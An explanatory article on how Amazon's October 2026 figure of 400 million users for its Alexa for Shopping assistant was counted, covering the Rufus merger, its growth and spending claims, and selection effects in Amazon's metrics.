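# Alexa for Shopping's 400 million users: how Amazon's October 2026 figure was counted, compared and used

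## What Amazon announced and what Alexa for Shopping is

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant in Amazon's online store. On 29 October 2026, the day it published its third-quarter results, Amazon said that more than 400 million customers had used the assistant in the past 12 months. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the figure that day on a call with stock analysts. He also said that customers' "interactions" with the assistant had grown 570% in a year, and that its users in the United States spend 50% more per order than other customers.

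Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports that Jassy also told analysts few people shop through outside AI agents yet, because the experience is "still not great" and no easier than going straight to the retailer. Amazon expects to work with such agents, but he believes that Alexa for Shopping will be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon". Customers who shop through an outside agent do not see the advertisements in Amazon's store, and Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the quarter, less than the analysts had forecast. Jassy said that outside agents had not caused the shortfall. Amazon (2026) reported total net sales of $201.9 billion for the quarter, up 12% from a year earlier.

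The announcement came 39 days after Amazon began to block Muse, an agent made by Meta, from its store. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) described the dispute late on 20 September. Muse, which Meta released early that month, connects to a user's calendar, email and other phone functions and carries out tasks on its own, including shopping. Walmart and Best Buy have signed up as partners, but Amazon has not. Jassy did not mention Muse by name on the call, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). The standoff may not last. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on 25 November that the two companies were in talks to end it.

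### Assistants, agents and "horizontal" agents

Amazon calls Alexa for Shopping an "agentic AI assistant", a term that combines two different functions. An assistant answers questions, such as which headphones stay in place on a run, and the shopper then finds the product, puts it in the cart and pays. A shopping agent carries out some or all of those later steps for the shopper. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, quotes Jassy in February 2026 on agents that can "navigate, compare and transact" for customers. In a memo on generative AI that Amazon published, he named shopping, travel and daily chores as work that people would hand to agents.

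Many products, including Amazon's, do some of each. A practical way to classify a function is by whether it can charge the customer without a further tap. Most of Alexa for Shopping's functions cannot do this.

"Horizontal agent" is Jassy's term for a general assistant that works across many shops, such as Muse, or ChatGPT when someone shops with it. He contrasts these with the agent a retailer builds for its own store. Retail Brew's *Amazon CEO says shoppers will choose retailers over third-party AI platforms* (2026) gives the fullest version of his reasoning, from the February results call. He said horizontal agents are "pretty good at aggregating selection" but lack the customer's shopping history and get many product details and prices wrong. A retailer can also offer low prices, fast delivery and a relationship the customer trusts. Jassy was open to a deal if the "value exchange" suited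 both sides. In October he added that Amazon's assistant already has the customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Alexa for Shopping also lists products that Amazon does not sell, through a feature called Shop Direct. For some of these products, a button called Buy for Me has Amazon complete the purchase on the other merchant's site. Jassy's use of "horizontal" therefore has more to do with who runs an agent than with where it can shop.

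### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon introduced Rufus, its first AI shopping assistant, in February 2024 and opened it to all US customers in the Amazon Shopping app and on desktop later that year. Rufus began as a way to ask about products in ordinary language. By 2025 it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova, and a custom model that Amazon said drew on the product catalogue, customer reviews, shoppers' questions and answers, and the wider web. Rufus could also buy an item once its price fell far enough, so the most agent-like part of today's product predates the name Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, by Amazon's count.

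Alexa+ came from another part of the company and is the generative-AI version of Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. People use it to control smart-home devices, make reservations and organize family schedules. Customers without Prime, Amazon's paid membership, at first paid $19.99 a month for it, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

On 13 May 2026 Amazon combined Rufus with the shopping side of Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping. Rufus contributed product knowledge and the record of what a customer had bought, and Alexa+ contributed what the customer had told it at home. Amazon's launch post gives the example of a parent who talks through a science-fair project with an Echo speaker, settles on a homemade volcano, and the next day asks the shopping app for supplies without explaining the project again. In another, a customer types a dishwasher's error code into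 the search bar, and the assistant already has the make of the machine from an earlier search for detergent. These are Amazon's own examples of its product working well, but they do show the purpose of the merger. The trade-off, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* observed on launch day, is that the experience depends on Amazon keeping a customer's shopping and conversation history across devices. Customers can review that history and ask the assistant what it has stored about them.

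Amazon's own accounts differ on how new the product was in May. In the launch post, Amazon presents Alexa for Shopping as a new assistant. On a help page about prices, it writes that it renamed Rufus on 13 May, and in its guide to the assistant's features it dates the launch of Alexa for Shopping to February 2024, the month Rufus appeared. The trade magazine Chain Store Age describes Rufus as a function inside the new assistant, no longer offered separately. For someone who already used Rufus in the app, "renamed" fairly describes much of the change, though the shared memory was new. This matters for the 400 million figure because a 12-month window ending in autumn 2026 includes more than six months of Rufus.

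The assistant is free to any US customer who signs in to an Amazon account, and it does not require a Prime membership, an Echo device or the Alexa app. Customers open it from an icon in the bottom navigation bar of the shopping app or at the top of the desktop site. On an Echo Show, which has a screen, they can browse the full store by voice or touch. Amazon offers some features outside the United States, such as price history, which is available in nine countries, including India, Japan and Germany. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, customers who ask the assistant in the store to set a timer or turn on the living-room lights may have to continue in the Alexa app or on Alexa.com.

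### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer wants wireless headphones for less than the current price. They open the shopping app and type a question into the main search bar, such as which headphones suit long flights. The search software detects the question and brings in Alexa for Shopping to answer it. The customer can also open a separate chat window.

Search results may appear below an AI overview, which is a short generated summary of the product category and what to look for in it. Amazon puts similar overviews on individual product pages. By May they had reached millions of customers, and Amazon was extending them to all US shoppers. Someone who has never tapped the Alexa icon can therefore see the assistant's output during an ordinary search.

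The customer then selects two or three pairs from the results, and the assistant shows their features, prices and reviews side by side. The customer can open the page for the pair they like best and click a link next to the price to see its history over the past 30, 90 or 365 days. They can get the same information by asking whether the headphones have been on sale lately. Up to this point, the assistant has only provided information, and the customer has made all the choices and spent nothing.

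Auto Buy lets the assistant place the order itself. The customer opens the chat on the product page and types a request to buy the headphones when they are, for example, 30% off. The assistant then shows the terms of the price alert for review. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, which tested the feature under its old name, found that the customer has to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" before the software may purchase anything. Otherwise, the request remains a price alert and the customer only gets a message. Once the box is ticked, the software checks the price every 30 minutes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, and places the order when the price reaches the target.

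Auto Buy sends the order to the customer's default address and charges the default payment method. The customer is then notified and has 24 hours to cancel at no charge. When Rufus gained the feature, Chain Store Age reported that a request lapses after six months if it hasn't met its target. Amazon kept Auto Buy after the merger and promotes it in its advice for holiday shoppers. The assistant is free to everyone, but Auto Buy, its clearest case of acting as an agent, had tighter conditions. As of May 2026, Techlicious, a consumer technology site, found that it required a paid Prime membership and covered only items that Amazon ships itself.

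Auto Buy is one of several ways to buy through the assistant, and they differ in how much the customer has to approve.

| Way of buying | What the software does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Cart by request | Finds past or favourite items and adds them to the cart | Checks out |
| Scheduled Action | Researches products on a schedule or under a set condition, then sends a notice or fills the cart | Sets up the task, reviews the cart and checks out |
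| Auto Buy | Watches a price and places the order at the target | Ticks the box in advance; can cancel within 24 hours |
| Buy for Me | Completes a purchase at another merchant with the customer's Amazon payment and delivery details | Taps the Buy for Me button |

Scheduled Actions are less autonomous than they can look, because they can add a product to the cart but not buy it. For example, a customer can ask for a particular sunscreen to be added if its price drops to $10 and they have not bought any in the last two months, and the software will keep checking both conditions. Of the four, only Auto Buy can spend money while the customer is doing something else, and the customer may have consented months earlier.

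### The functions added by late October

On the day of the results, Amazon also announced that Alexa for Shopping could handle more than 100 everyday tasks across the store. Most involve steps before or after a purchase. Customers can create and edit shopping lists, add items to a wedding or baby registry, and change where a driver should leave a package. They can also skip the next delivery under Subscribe & Save, Amazon's scheme for recurring orders, or switch deliveries to every three months.

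Billing is the other large group. Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, mentions questions about an unfamiliar charge, a gift card balance or a late refund. None of these tasks is hard, as Sood remarks, but finding the right option in Amazon's app can be a nuisance, and the assistant saves the customer that search. Some of this is agent-like, in that the software changes a setting or a delivery, but it is quite different from choosing and buying a product. A customer can use Alexa for Shopping to ask about a late refund without shopping for anything.

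Accounts differ on whether all 100 or so tasks are new. Walk-Morris (2026), in *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions*, describes them as additions, and so does Constantin. Amazon's guide says only that the assistant "can now handle" more than 100 actions, which could include some it handled before. Either way, functions that Amazon announced on 29 October probably contributed little to a user count published the same day. The functions are available to US customers in the app and on the website.

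The same guide describes Update Me When, a feature that checks Amazon and the wider web for news a customer has asked about, such as a new Kindle, an author's next book or an artist's tour dates, and sends a notification. Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president in charge of conversational shopping, said the aim was to make "every part of shopping as convenient as possible". In November the company took the assistant beyond its own app and devices. *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026) reported that customers in the United States would be able to shop with Alexa by text message, at first by invitation.

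## Who is counted among the 400 million

The 400 million are the customers who used Amazon's assistant at least once in a year. Someone who asked it a single question is counted the same as someone who consults it before every order, so the total doesn't measure how many customers used it only once.

Constantin takes the figure from Amazon's results and says it covers the past 12 months. Herrera takes it from Jassy's remarks on the call and gives the period as "the last year". Amazon (2026) was more exact three months earlier, in a July post on its stores business: "Over 350 million customers have used it in the last 12 months." Retail Dive (2026) reported that Jassy gave the same number and period on that month's call. The October figure seems to be an update of the same measure.

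Amazon's July sentence sets no minimum number of uses, so "used" most naturally means used at least once. If Amazon did require several uses, counting everyone with at least one would have given a higher figure, which the company would have had good reason to publish instead.

The figure therefore counts users over 12 months. Technology companies more often report monthly active users, the number of people who used a service in a given month, and some report daily users. A 12-month count is at least as large as the count for any month within it, and usually much larger, because it includes people who use the service only once or twice a year. Meta's figure of more than 10 million for Muse instead counts people who have set up the agent.

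### Seven months of Rufus

Amazon reported the figure in October, but the 12 months it covers may have ended earlier. Neither Constantin nor Herrera gives a closing date. It could be 30 September, the last day of the quarter. It could also be close to the announcement, because Amazon's results releases list achievements of this sort as highlights since the last earnings announcement, not as highlights of the quarter.

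If the 365-day window closed on 30 September 2026, it opened on 1 October 2025. The assistant was called Rufus until Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, so it had the old name for 224 of those days. If the window closed on 29 October instead, it had the old name for 195 days, which is still more than half of the period.

Amazon very likely included those months rather than counting only customers who came after the merger. In its July statement, it gave a 12-month count for Alexa for Shopping, which was then 11 weeks old. It also reported that interactions had risen more than fivefold in a year, a comparison that has to start in spring 2025, when the store's assistant was Rufus. Amazon evidently treats Rufus and Alexa for Shopping as one product under successive names, as it does in its guide to the assistant.

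Some of the 400 million may never have seen the name "Alexa for Shopping". The total includes, for example, a customer who asked Rufus for gift ideas in December and has not been back. The number of people who have used the merged product since May could be much lower than 400 million. Neither of the totals Amazon has announced since the merger shows that number, because both include people who used the assistant only before May.

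Any customers who turned to Amazon's assistant because Muse no longer worked in the store could have made only a small difference to the total. If the 12-month window closed on 30 September, Muse existed for less than one of those months and was blocked for only 11 days. Even if the window closed on 29 October, the block would cover only about 40 days.

### What counts as using it

A simple chatbot's users are the people who have typed a question to it. It is harder to define who uses Amazon's assistant because parts of it appear all over the store. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) lists the things customers can do with it: ask questions in the main search bar, create shopping guides, get "category and product insights" in search results and on product pages, compare products, look up a year of prices, and automate purchases. Neither this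 list nor the July statement specifies which of these make someone a user in the count.

A customer who looks at a price history chart without chatting with the assistant, and perhaps without thinking of the chart as AI, may still count as a user. Amazon's July post lists price history among the assistant's features, and the next sentence gives the number of customers who "have used it". Read plainly, that includes anyone who has looked at the chart. This is an inference from two neighbouring sentences, and Amazon's internal rule could be stricter.

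AI overviews are a more doubtful case because they appear without the customer asking for them. If seeing one counted as use, the total would eventually approach the number of people who search Amazon's store in the countries that have the feature. Overviews probably explain little of the count up to May, when they had reached only "millions" of customers, but they could have contributed much more as Amazon extended them across the United States.

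Shoppers can also reach the assistant through advertisements. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced "prompts" in Rufus, which are AI-written advertisements that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one opens a conversation with the assistant. According to Amazon Ads, almost one in five shoppers who engage with a prompt keep chatting about the advertised brand. The rest may stop there or ask about something else. If a click alone counts, the 400 million include people whose only contact with the assistant was one tap on an advertisement. Existing advertising campaigns are automatically eligible for the format, so shoppers are quite likely to see one.

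Amazon has not explained whether the total includes customers who shop by voice on an Echo Show, who have been using Alexa for Shopping since May. Before the merger, Amazon reported on Rufus and on shopping through Alexa+ separately. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) gave a customer count for Rufus, but for Alexa+ it said only that customers were completing four times as many shopping conversations that ended in a purchase as with the original Alexa. If the total does include voice shoppers, Amazon has not explained whether it also went back and added people who shopped through Alexa+ before the merger. Adding them would have immediately raised the 12-month count.

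A separate figure for Alexa is easy to confuse with this one. In its second-quarter release, Amazon (2026) wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "new Alexa experiences", but it gave no period and did not define the experiences. Many of those customers must also use the shopping assistant, so the two numbers cannot be added together. Amazon Ads also uses "hundreds of millions" for Alexa+, but it is counting devices on which the service is available, and a household may have several.

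These uncertainties matter most for comparisons over time. Amazon introduced the advertising prompts, the wider overviews and the link with Alexa+ during the past year. Depending on how Amazon counts users, each of these could have added customers to the total who would not have been counted in 2025 for much the same shopping.

### Accounts, people and countries

Amazon counts "customers", which in practice probably means accounts. Because US customers have to sign in, Amazon can recognize a customer who asks questions on both a phone and a laptop and count them once. Many websites that rely on browser data cannot do this reliably. The 400 million should therefore include relatively few duplicates from people using several devices.

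The number of accounts can still differ from the number of people. A couple who share a login would appear as one customer, and so might a family that talks to the Echo Show in the kitchen. Someone with two accounts may appear twice. Plenty of people presumably have a work account as well as their own, since Amazon says that Amazon Business, its service for workplace buyers, had reached $60 billion in annualized gross sales by July. Amazon has not said whether it merges duplicates, and there is no public basis for deciding whether shared logins lower the count more than duplicate accounts raise it.

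The total must include customers outside the United States, which has only about 340 million inhabitants, children included. Amazon's July release supports this, describing growth in the assistant's active users as "worldwide" while labeling the figure for spending per order as American. The user and spending numbers appeared side by side in October, but they cover different groups of customers, and Amazon has not disclosed how many of the 400 million are US customers.

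Amazon hasn't given a breakdown for any other country either. The product varies by country, so a user in India may have had an assistant with fewer features than a user in Ohio. Amazon also expanded Alexa+ during that period, first to Mexico, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain, and then to Germany, Austria, France and Brazil, according to its releases for the first two quarters of 2026. If the total includes voice shopping, those launches could account for some of its growth.

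Without a current total for Amazon's active customers, the 400 million could be most of them or a much smaller share. The business highlights in Amazon's releases for the third quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 don't include that total. Retail Dive quotes Amazon's finance chief on double-digit growth in Prime membership but doesn't give the number of members.

Even a published customer total could leave out some of the assistant's users. Retailers often define an active customer as an account that has placed an order within a set period, but the assistant's users include people who asked a question and bought nothing.

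### The earlier counts

Amazon announced its first count in this series a year before the 400 million. The four counts cover three different kinds of period.

| Source of the count | Customers | Period | Name at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of 30 October 2025 | 250 million | 2025 to date, so nine or ten months | Rufus |
| Amazon Ads, June 2026 | Over 300 million | Calendar year 2025 | Rufus |
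| Results call of 30 July 2026 | Over 350 million | Last 12 months | Rufus, then Alexa for Shopping |
| Results of 29 October 2026 | More than 400 million | Past 12 months | Rufus, then Alexa for Shopping |

The October 2025 figure is the easiest to misread. PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* reports it as 250 million "active customers", which many readers would take to mean monthly users. But Amazon wrote in its results release that 250 million customers had used Rufus "this year", so the figure was a running total since January. Amazon's highlights for the first quarter of 2026 mention Rufus only in connection with advertising and give no number of users.

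The last three counts each cover 12 months, so they can reasonably be compared with each other. The first, 250 million, cannot be compared with them because it covers a shorter period. Adding the last months of 2024 to make up a full year could only have raised that figure. Taking the round numbers at face value, the 12-month total therefore grew by at most 60% between October 2025 and October 2026.

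The rise from 350 million to 400 million is the number of customers who entered the count minus the number who left it, so it does not mean that 50 million people tried the assistant for the first time over the summer. If both windows closed at the end of a quarter, they share the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Customers who last used Rufus in July, August or September 2025 dropped out. Customers who used the assistant in those months of 2026, but not in the preceding 12 months, came in. If 20 million dropped out, 70 million came in; if 60 million dropped out, 110 million came in. Some of those who came in could have tried Rufus in 2024 and returned.

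The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, makes the rise slightly more impressive. Amazon said in its October release that it held the sale in the third quarter in 2025 but, for most large countries, in the second quarter in 2026. In those countries, the twelve months from July 2025 to June 2026 therefore include two Prime Days, while the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026 include only one. The total rose even though people who had used Rufus only during the 2025 sale were no longer counted.

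The true increase could be anywhere from a few million to more than 90 million, because "over 350 million" could mean anything from just above 350 million to just below 400 million, and the October number has a similar margin. The series is therefore weak evidence that growth is speeding up, even though the total took six or seven months to go from 300 million to 350 million and only about three to reach 400 million. The merger also happened between the first and last of those three totals, and any change in what Amazon counts as use would show up as growth.

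### How many use it in a month

Amazon has not published a monthly figure to go with the 400 million, and very different monthly figures could produce that annual total. A service with 70 million users every month would reach 400 million in a year if 30 million of the users in each of the last 11 months had not used it earlier that year. A service with 180 million monthly users would reach the same total if only 20 million users in each of those 11 months were new that year.

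| | High turnover | Low turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Users in each month | 70 million | 180 million |
| New to the window in each later month | 30 million | 20 million |
| Users over 12 months | 70 + 11 × 30 = 400 million | 180 + 11 × 20 = 400 million |
| New users as a share of a later month's total | 43% | 11% |
| Average number of months in which a customer used it | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The last row is the number of monthly users multiplied by 12 and divided by 400 million. In the high-turnover case, the typical customer uses the assistant a couple of times a year, perhaps before an expensive purchase. In the low-turnover case, people use it to shop for nearly half the year. An advertiser or a rival would want to know which case applies to Amazon, but Jassy could make the same announcement in either.

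The annual total is consistent with an even wider range of monthly averages, from about 33 million to 400 million. The average would be about 33 million if every customer had used the assistant in only one of the 12 months, and 400 million if every customer had used it in all 12.

Someone who has used Rufus since 2024 still counts as new to the window the first time they open it after the window starts. In a real service, the number of people new to the window would tend to fall over the year, because most regular users would have appeared in the first few months. The examples keep this number constant for simplicity.

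They also assume that the service is not growing, but Amazon's is. Amazon reported in July that active users had nearly doubled in a year, though it did not specify whether "active" meant active in a month or in the whole quarter. When a service is growing, its latest month has more users than its average month. If monthly users climbed steadily from 50 million at the start of the window to 100 million at the end, the average would be 75 million, and the final month would be a third above it.

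Amazon's two counts for 2025 give a rough check on how quickly new people arrive. Both start on 1 January, so nobody can drop out between them, and the difference of about 50 million is the number of customers whose first use of Rufus that year came in the closing months. That works out to about 17 million people a month if the earlier count ran to the end of September, or 25 million if it ran to the end of October. These rates are close to those in the examples, but they come from the holiday season, when more people shop.

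Any monthly figure worked out from Amazon's annual totals is close to a guess. If the same arithmetic is applied to all of 2025, 17 million new customers a month would imply about 117 million monthly users, while 25 million new customers a month would imply only 25 million. The lower result is plainly unrealistic, because it would mean that nobody ever came back for a second month. But moving the undisclosed closing date by one month is enough to change the answer from one to the other.

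## What the growth and spending figures show

Amazon has not disclosed how often its customers use the assistant, but it does report how fast that use is growing. Jassy announced in October that "customer interactions" had risen 570%, which means there were 6.7 times as many as a year earlier, because the increase is added to the original 100%. Constantin and Herrera both report the percentage without a total for either year, so the rise could have been, for example, from 100 million interactions to 670 million or from 1 billion to 6.7 billion.

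Neither reporter gives Amazon's definition of an interaction. A customer who asks about running shoes, then wide fittings, then returns may have had one interaction or three. If Amazon counts each message, longer conversations raise the total even when no more people start conversations.

The 570% growth figure probably compares the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025, as is usual on a results call. In that case, Prime Day's move to the second quarter makes the growth look slightly smaller than it was. Amazon estimates the effect on its total sales growth at about four percentage points. The effect on the assistant could be larger, because people compare many prices during a sale, but it would still be small compared with 570%.

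### Active users and what each of them does

Figures from earlier in 2026 make it possible to roughly separate growth in users from growth in activity per user. In April, Jassy said that monthly active users of Rufus were up more than 115% in a year and engagement nearly 400%, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race*. In the July statement quoted by eCommerceNews Australia, Amazon described active users as "nearly doubling" and interactions as "up over 5x". The table assumes that "engagement" in April meant interactions, which is likely but not certain.

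| Quarter of 2026 | Active users, against a year earlier | Interactions, against a year earlier | Interactions per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than 2.15 times | Nearly 5 times | About 2.3 times |
| Second | Nearly 2 times | Over 5 times | More than 2.5 times |
| Third | No figure | 6.7 times | 3.4 times, if active users doubled |

In the second quarter, the average active user had at least two and a half times as many interactions as a year before. If "up over 5x" meant an increase of five times the original number, total interactions were six times as high and interactions per user were about three times as high.

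The second-quarter ratio depends on the period over which active users nearly doubled. PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026) reports that they did so "during the quarter", which suggests that the assistant had almost twice as many users in June as in March. Retail Dive (2026) reports the increase as a comparison with the second quarter of 2025. Retail Dive's version is probably right, because Amazon's head of investor relations said at the start of the July call that all comparisons were with the same period of 2025 unless stated otherwise, according to the transcript that the software company VectorShift published.

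The arithmetic also supports Retail Dive's reading. Monthly users had already more than doubled in the year to the first quarter. If they had doubled again by June, there would have been perhaps four times as many as a year before, and Jassy would have had a much better figure to announce. With five times as many interactions in total, each user would have had only about 25% more than before.

Growth in users has slowed in percentage terms. In October 2025, PYMNTS reported 140% growth alongside the count of 250 million Rufus customers. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported that monthly users had more than doubled, so the 140% probably refers to monthly users rather than the 250 million. Growth was 115% in the first quarter of 2026 and just under 100% in the second. Such a slowdown is normal for a growing product, and the number of people added may still be rising. For example, 140% growth from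 10 million users adds 14 million, and doubling the resulting 24 million adds another 24 million. Because the percentage growth in users has slowed, the faster growth in interactions this year has come from more interactions per user.

### Why interactions per user rose

Some of the rise probably comes from people using the assistant more. Jassy said in April that it had "substantially improved" over the past year. He also described shopping with AI as a conversation of several turns, in which the assistant asks questions and the customer narrows the request. Someone who used to ask Rufus only whether a jacket was machine washable may now ask five questions before choosing a jacket.

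Amazon has also put the assistant in more places. Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026) quotes Sky Canaves, a retail analyst at the research firm eMarketer, as saying that parts of the Amazon customer journey that didn't use to involve AI are "now increasingly AI-driven". The clearest example is the main search bar, which now sends some questions to the assistant. Suppose a customer types 20 queries a month into the search bar and asks Rufus one question in the chat window. If the search software starts passing four of the 20 queries to the assistant, Amazon records five interactions instead of one, even though the customer has typed the same words.

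The May merger may also have widened the definition, if Amazon then began counting shopping conversations on Echo speakers. Voice could be a sizeable addition. PYMNTS reported in April that people with Alexa+ talked to Alexa twice as much as with the older version and completed three times as many purchases on their devices. If Amazon added voice to the 2026 total but not the 2025 total, the growth rate includes a one-time jump. That jump would disappear from the comparison in the second half of 2027, when both years' totals would include voice.

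However, the merger cannot explain most of the growth. In the first quarter, which ended six weeks before Amazon merged the products, engagement was already nearly five times its level a year earlier. If interactions would otherwise have stayed at five times the previous year's level, the merger accounts for 1.7 of the 6.7, or about a quarter of the third quarter's interactions. Its share would be larger if growth was otherwise slowing. The advertising prompts that open a conversation with the assistant could have raised the first-quarter figure, because Amazon began introducing them in November 2025.

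Purchases have grown much more slowly. In the second quarter, customers worldwide bought 17% more items than a year earlier, according to VectorShift's transcript, while interactions rose more than fivefold. The number of interactions per item sold therefore more than quadrupled. Many of the additional interactions must have replaced ordinary searching and browsing, or come on top of it, without leading to an extra order. Some may reflect poor answers, since a customer who rephrases a question twice produces three interactions instead of one.

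### Spending per order

The other October figure is a 50% gap in spending per order between American customers who use Alexa for Shopping and those who do not. Retail Dive put the gap three months earlier at 40%, and PYMNTS put it at "more than 40%".

The figure measures the size of an order, not what a customer spends in a month or a year. A user who places two $60 orders a month spends $120, while a non-user who places four $40 orders spends $160. As Jassy worded it, the figure also compares customers who use the assistant with those who don't, rather than orders placed with and without its help. A user's average would therefore include orders placed without the assistant, such as a routine toothpaste reorder.

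The gap could exist even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. People are more likely to want advice before buying headphones than before reordering dishwasher tablets, so those who use the assistant are likely to buy more expensive things. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who chooses to use a product rather than by what the product does. The following example assumes that every order is worth either $90 or $30.

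| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders worth $90 | One half | One sixth |
| Share of orders worth $30 | One half | Five sixths |
| Average order | $60 | $40 |

Users in this example spend 50% more per order, the same gap that Jassy announced, but the assistant did not cause anyone to spend more. A pair of headphones costs $90 in both groups, and the users buy them more often. If Amazon compared only the people in each group who bought headphones, the gap would disappear.

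The assistant could also affect spending in ways that the gap doesn't show. Suppose it leads users to choose slightly better headphones, so that their larger orders rise from $90 to $99. Their average order becomes $64.50 and the gap widens to 61%, but the assistant has added only $4.50 per order, or 7.5%. Now suppose it instead helps them buy the same headphones for $81. Their average order falls to $55.50, which is still 39% more than non-users spend, although the assistant has reduced Amazon's revenue. This is quite possible, because the assistant offers price histories and price alerts.

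Amazon's sales are another reason to doubt that the assistant caused most of the gap. Suppose that users placed a quarter of North American orders in 2025 and half of them in 2026, in line with the near-doubling of active users, and that the assistant raised each user's average order from $40 to $60. The average order across all customers would then have risen 11%, from $45 to $50. Amazon's North American sales grew 16% in the second quarter, according to Amazon, and 6% in the third. Combining the two quarters removes most of the distortion from Prime Day and gives growth of about 11%. The assistant would have to account for all of that growth, leaving none for additional orders, new customers or higher advertising revenue. The shares of orders are invented, and smaller ones would make the claim easier to believe, but a 50% effect on a large part of Amazon's business should be visible in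 its results.

### From 40% to 50% in three months

The widening of the gap from July to October is also weak evidence that the assistant is getting better at selling, because the gap can widen simply when people move from one group to the other. Suppose that users average $60 per order and non-users about $43, a gap of 40%, and that one in seven of the non-users' orders comes from people who themselves average $60. When those people start using the assistant, the users' average stays at $60, but the remaining non-users average only $40. The gap is now 50%, although every customer is spending the same as before.

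The change may be smaller than ten percentage points, because "more than 40%" could mean 44%. Prime Day also complicates the comparison if the two figures describe the second and third quarters, because the sale changes what both groups buy and only the second quarter included it.

Amazon publishes similar comparisons for other services. PYMNTS reported in April that customers who buy perishable groceries for same-day delivery spend over 80% more than those who don't, and put nearly three times as many items in an order. But someone buying a week's food would order more items than someone buying a phone case, however good the delivery. Jassy said in July that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, according to Retail Dive. Some of them may have already been considering Prime, and others may have joined because membership makes Alexa+ cheaper.

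### The chance of a purchase

Amazon's October 2025 results gave a different measure of the assistant's commercial value: "Shoppers using Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase." On the earnings call, PYMNTS reported, Jassy spoke of customers who use Rufus "during a shopping trip", so the figure probably compares store visits with Rufus to visits without it. The 60% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 visits without Rufus end in a purchase, 16 in 100 visits with it do.

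A selection effect can also produce this number. In the next example, 30% of visits by people ready to buy end in a purchase, compared with 10% of visits by people just looking, and Rufus does not change either rate.

| | 1,000 visits with Rufus | 1,000 visits without Rufus |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 700 visits, 210 purchases | 250 visits, 75 purchases |
| Just looking | 300 visits, 30 purchases | 750 visits, 75 purchases |
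| All visits | 240 purchases | 150 purchases |

Visits with Rufus are 60% more likely to end in a purchase because more of them come from people who are ready to buy. For example, a customer who has almost decided on a tent might ask Rufus whether it fits in a small car and then buy it. Amazon would count this as a visit with Rufus that ended in a purchase.

Selection could instead make 60% an underestimate of Rufus's effect. Customers who know what they want may buy it without asking anything, while those who turn to Rufus may be undecided and would often have bought nothing without it. An underestimate seems less likely, because people also open Amazon's app to pass the time or check on a delivery, and those visits lower the purchase rate of the group without Rufus.

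The 60% figure dates from 2025, has no stated country and appears to compare visits, while the 50% figure dates from 2026 and compares American customers. Multiplying them therefore doesn't show that a visit with the assistant is worth 2.4 times as much as one without it.

### Nearly $12 billion in incremental sales

Amazon has also estimated the sales Rufus brought in. In October 2025, Jassy said Rufus was on track for more than $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales". By February 2026 the estimate was nearly $12 billion, according to Modern Retail. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the feature, so this is explicitly a claim about cause and effect, unlike the figures for spending and purchases.

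PYMNTS and Modern Retail both report the amounts without saying how they were calculated, and the method could greatly change the result. A company might credit the assistant with every purchase that follows a conversation. In the example of the 1,000 visits with Rufus, that would be 240 purchases. It might instead subtract the purchases made in the same number of visits without Rufus, which leaves 90. Or it might withhold the assistant from a random group of customers and compare them with the rest. That test would find no additional purchases, because Rufus changed nothing in the example.

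If Amazon uses "incremental" in its ordinary sense, the estimate covers only purchases that Rufus caused, not every purchase that followed a chat. Large online retailers routinely run randomized tests on their own sites, so the estimate may well rest on one. But without knowing the method, outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate is careful or just compares users with non-users.

Both amounts are annualized, meaning that Amazon scaled up the sales of a shorter period to a year, as when $1 billion in one month becomes $12 billion. Neither is therefore a total for 2025. If each was based on the latest quarter, the holiday season could explain the whole increase. Amazon's net sales were $180.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $213.4 billion (Amazon, 2026) in the fourth, an increase of 18%. If Rufus had added the same share of sales in both quarters, an annual rate of $10 billion would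 have become $11.8 billion. Amazon may have used a longer period or adjusted for the season, in which case more of the rise would be real growth.

The estimated $12 billion is less than 2% of Amazon's 2025 net sales, which were a little over $700 billion including its cloud business. The share could be lower still if the estimate counts the full price of goods from independent sellers, because net sales include only Amazon's fees on those goods. The estimate averages about $40 for each of the 300 million customers who used Rufus that year, or roughly one modest extra order. This effect is plausible, and much smaller than a reader might expect from the 50% and 60% figures.

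### What a randomized experiment can show

A randomized experiment avoids the selection effect because customers don't choose whether they get the assistant. Amazon could hide it from a random 1% of American customers and compare their spending with everyone else's. The comparison has to include everyone with access, whether or not they use the assistant. If Amazon dropped those who ignored it, it would again be comparing people who like to use the assistant with people in general.

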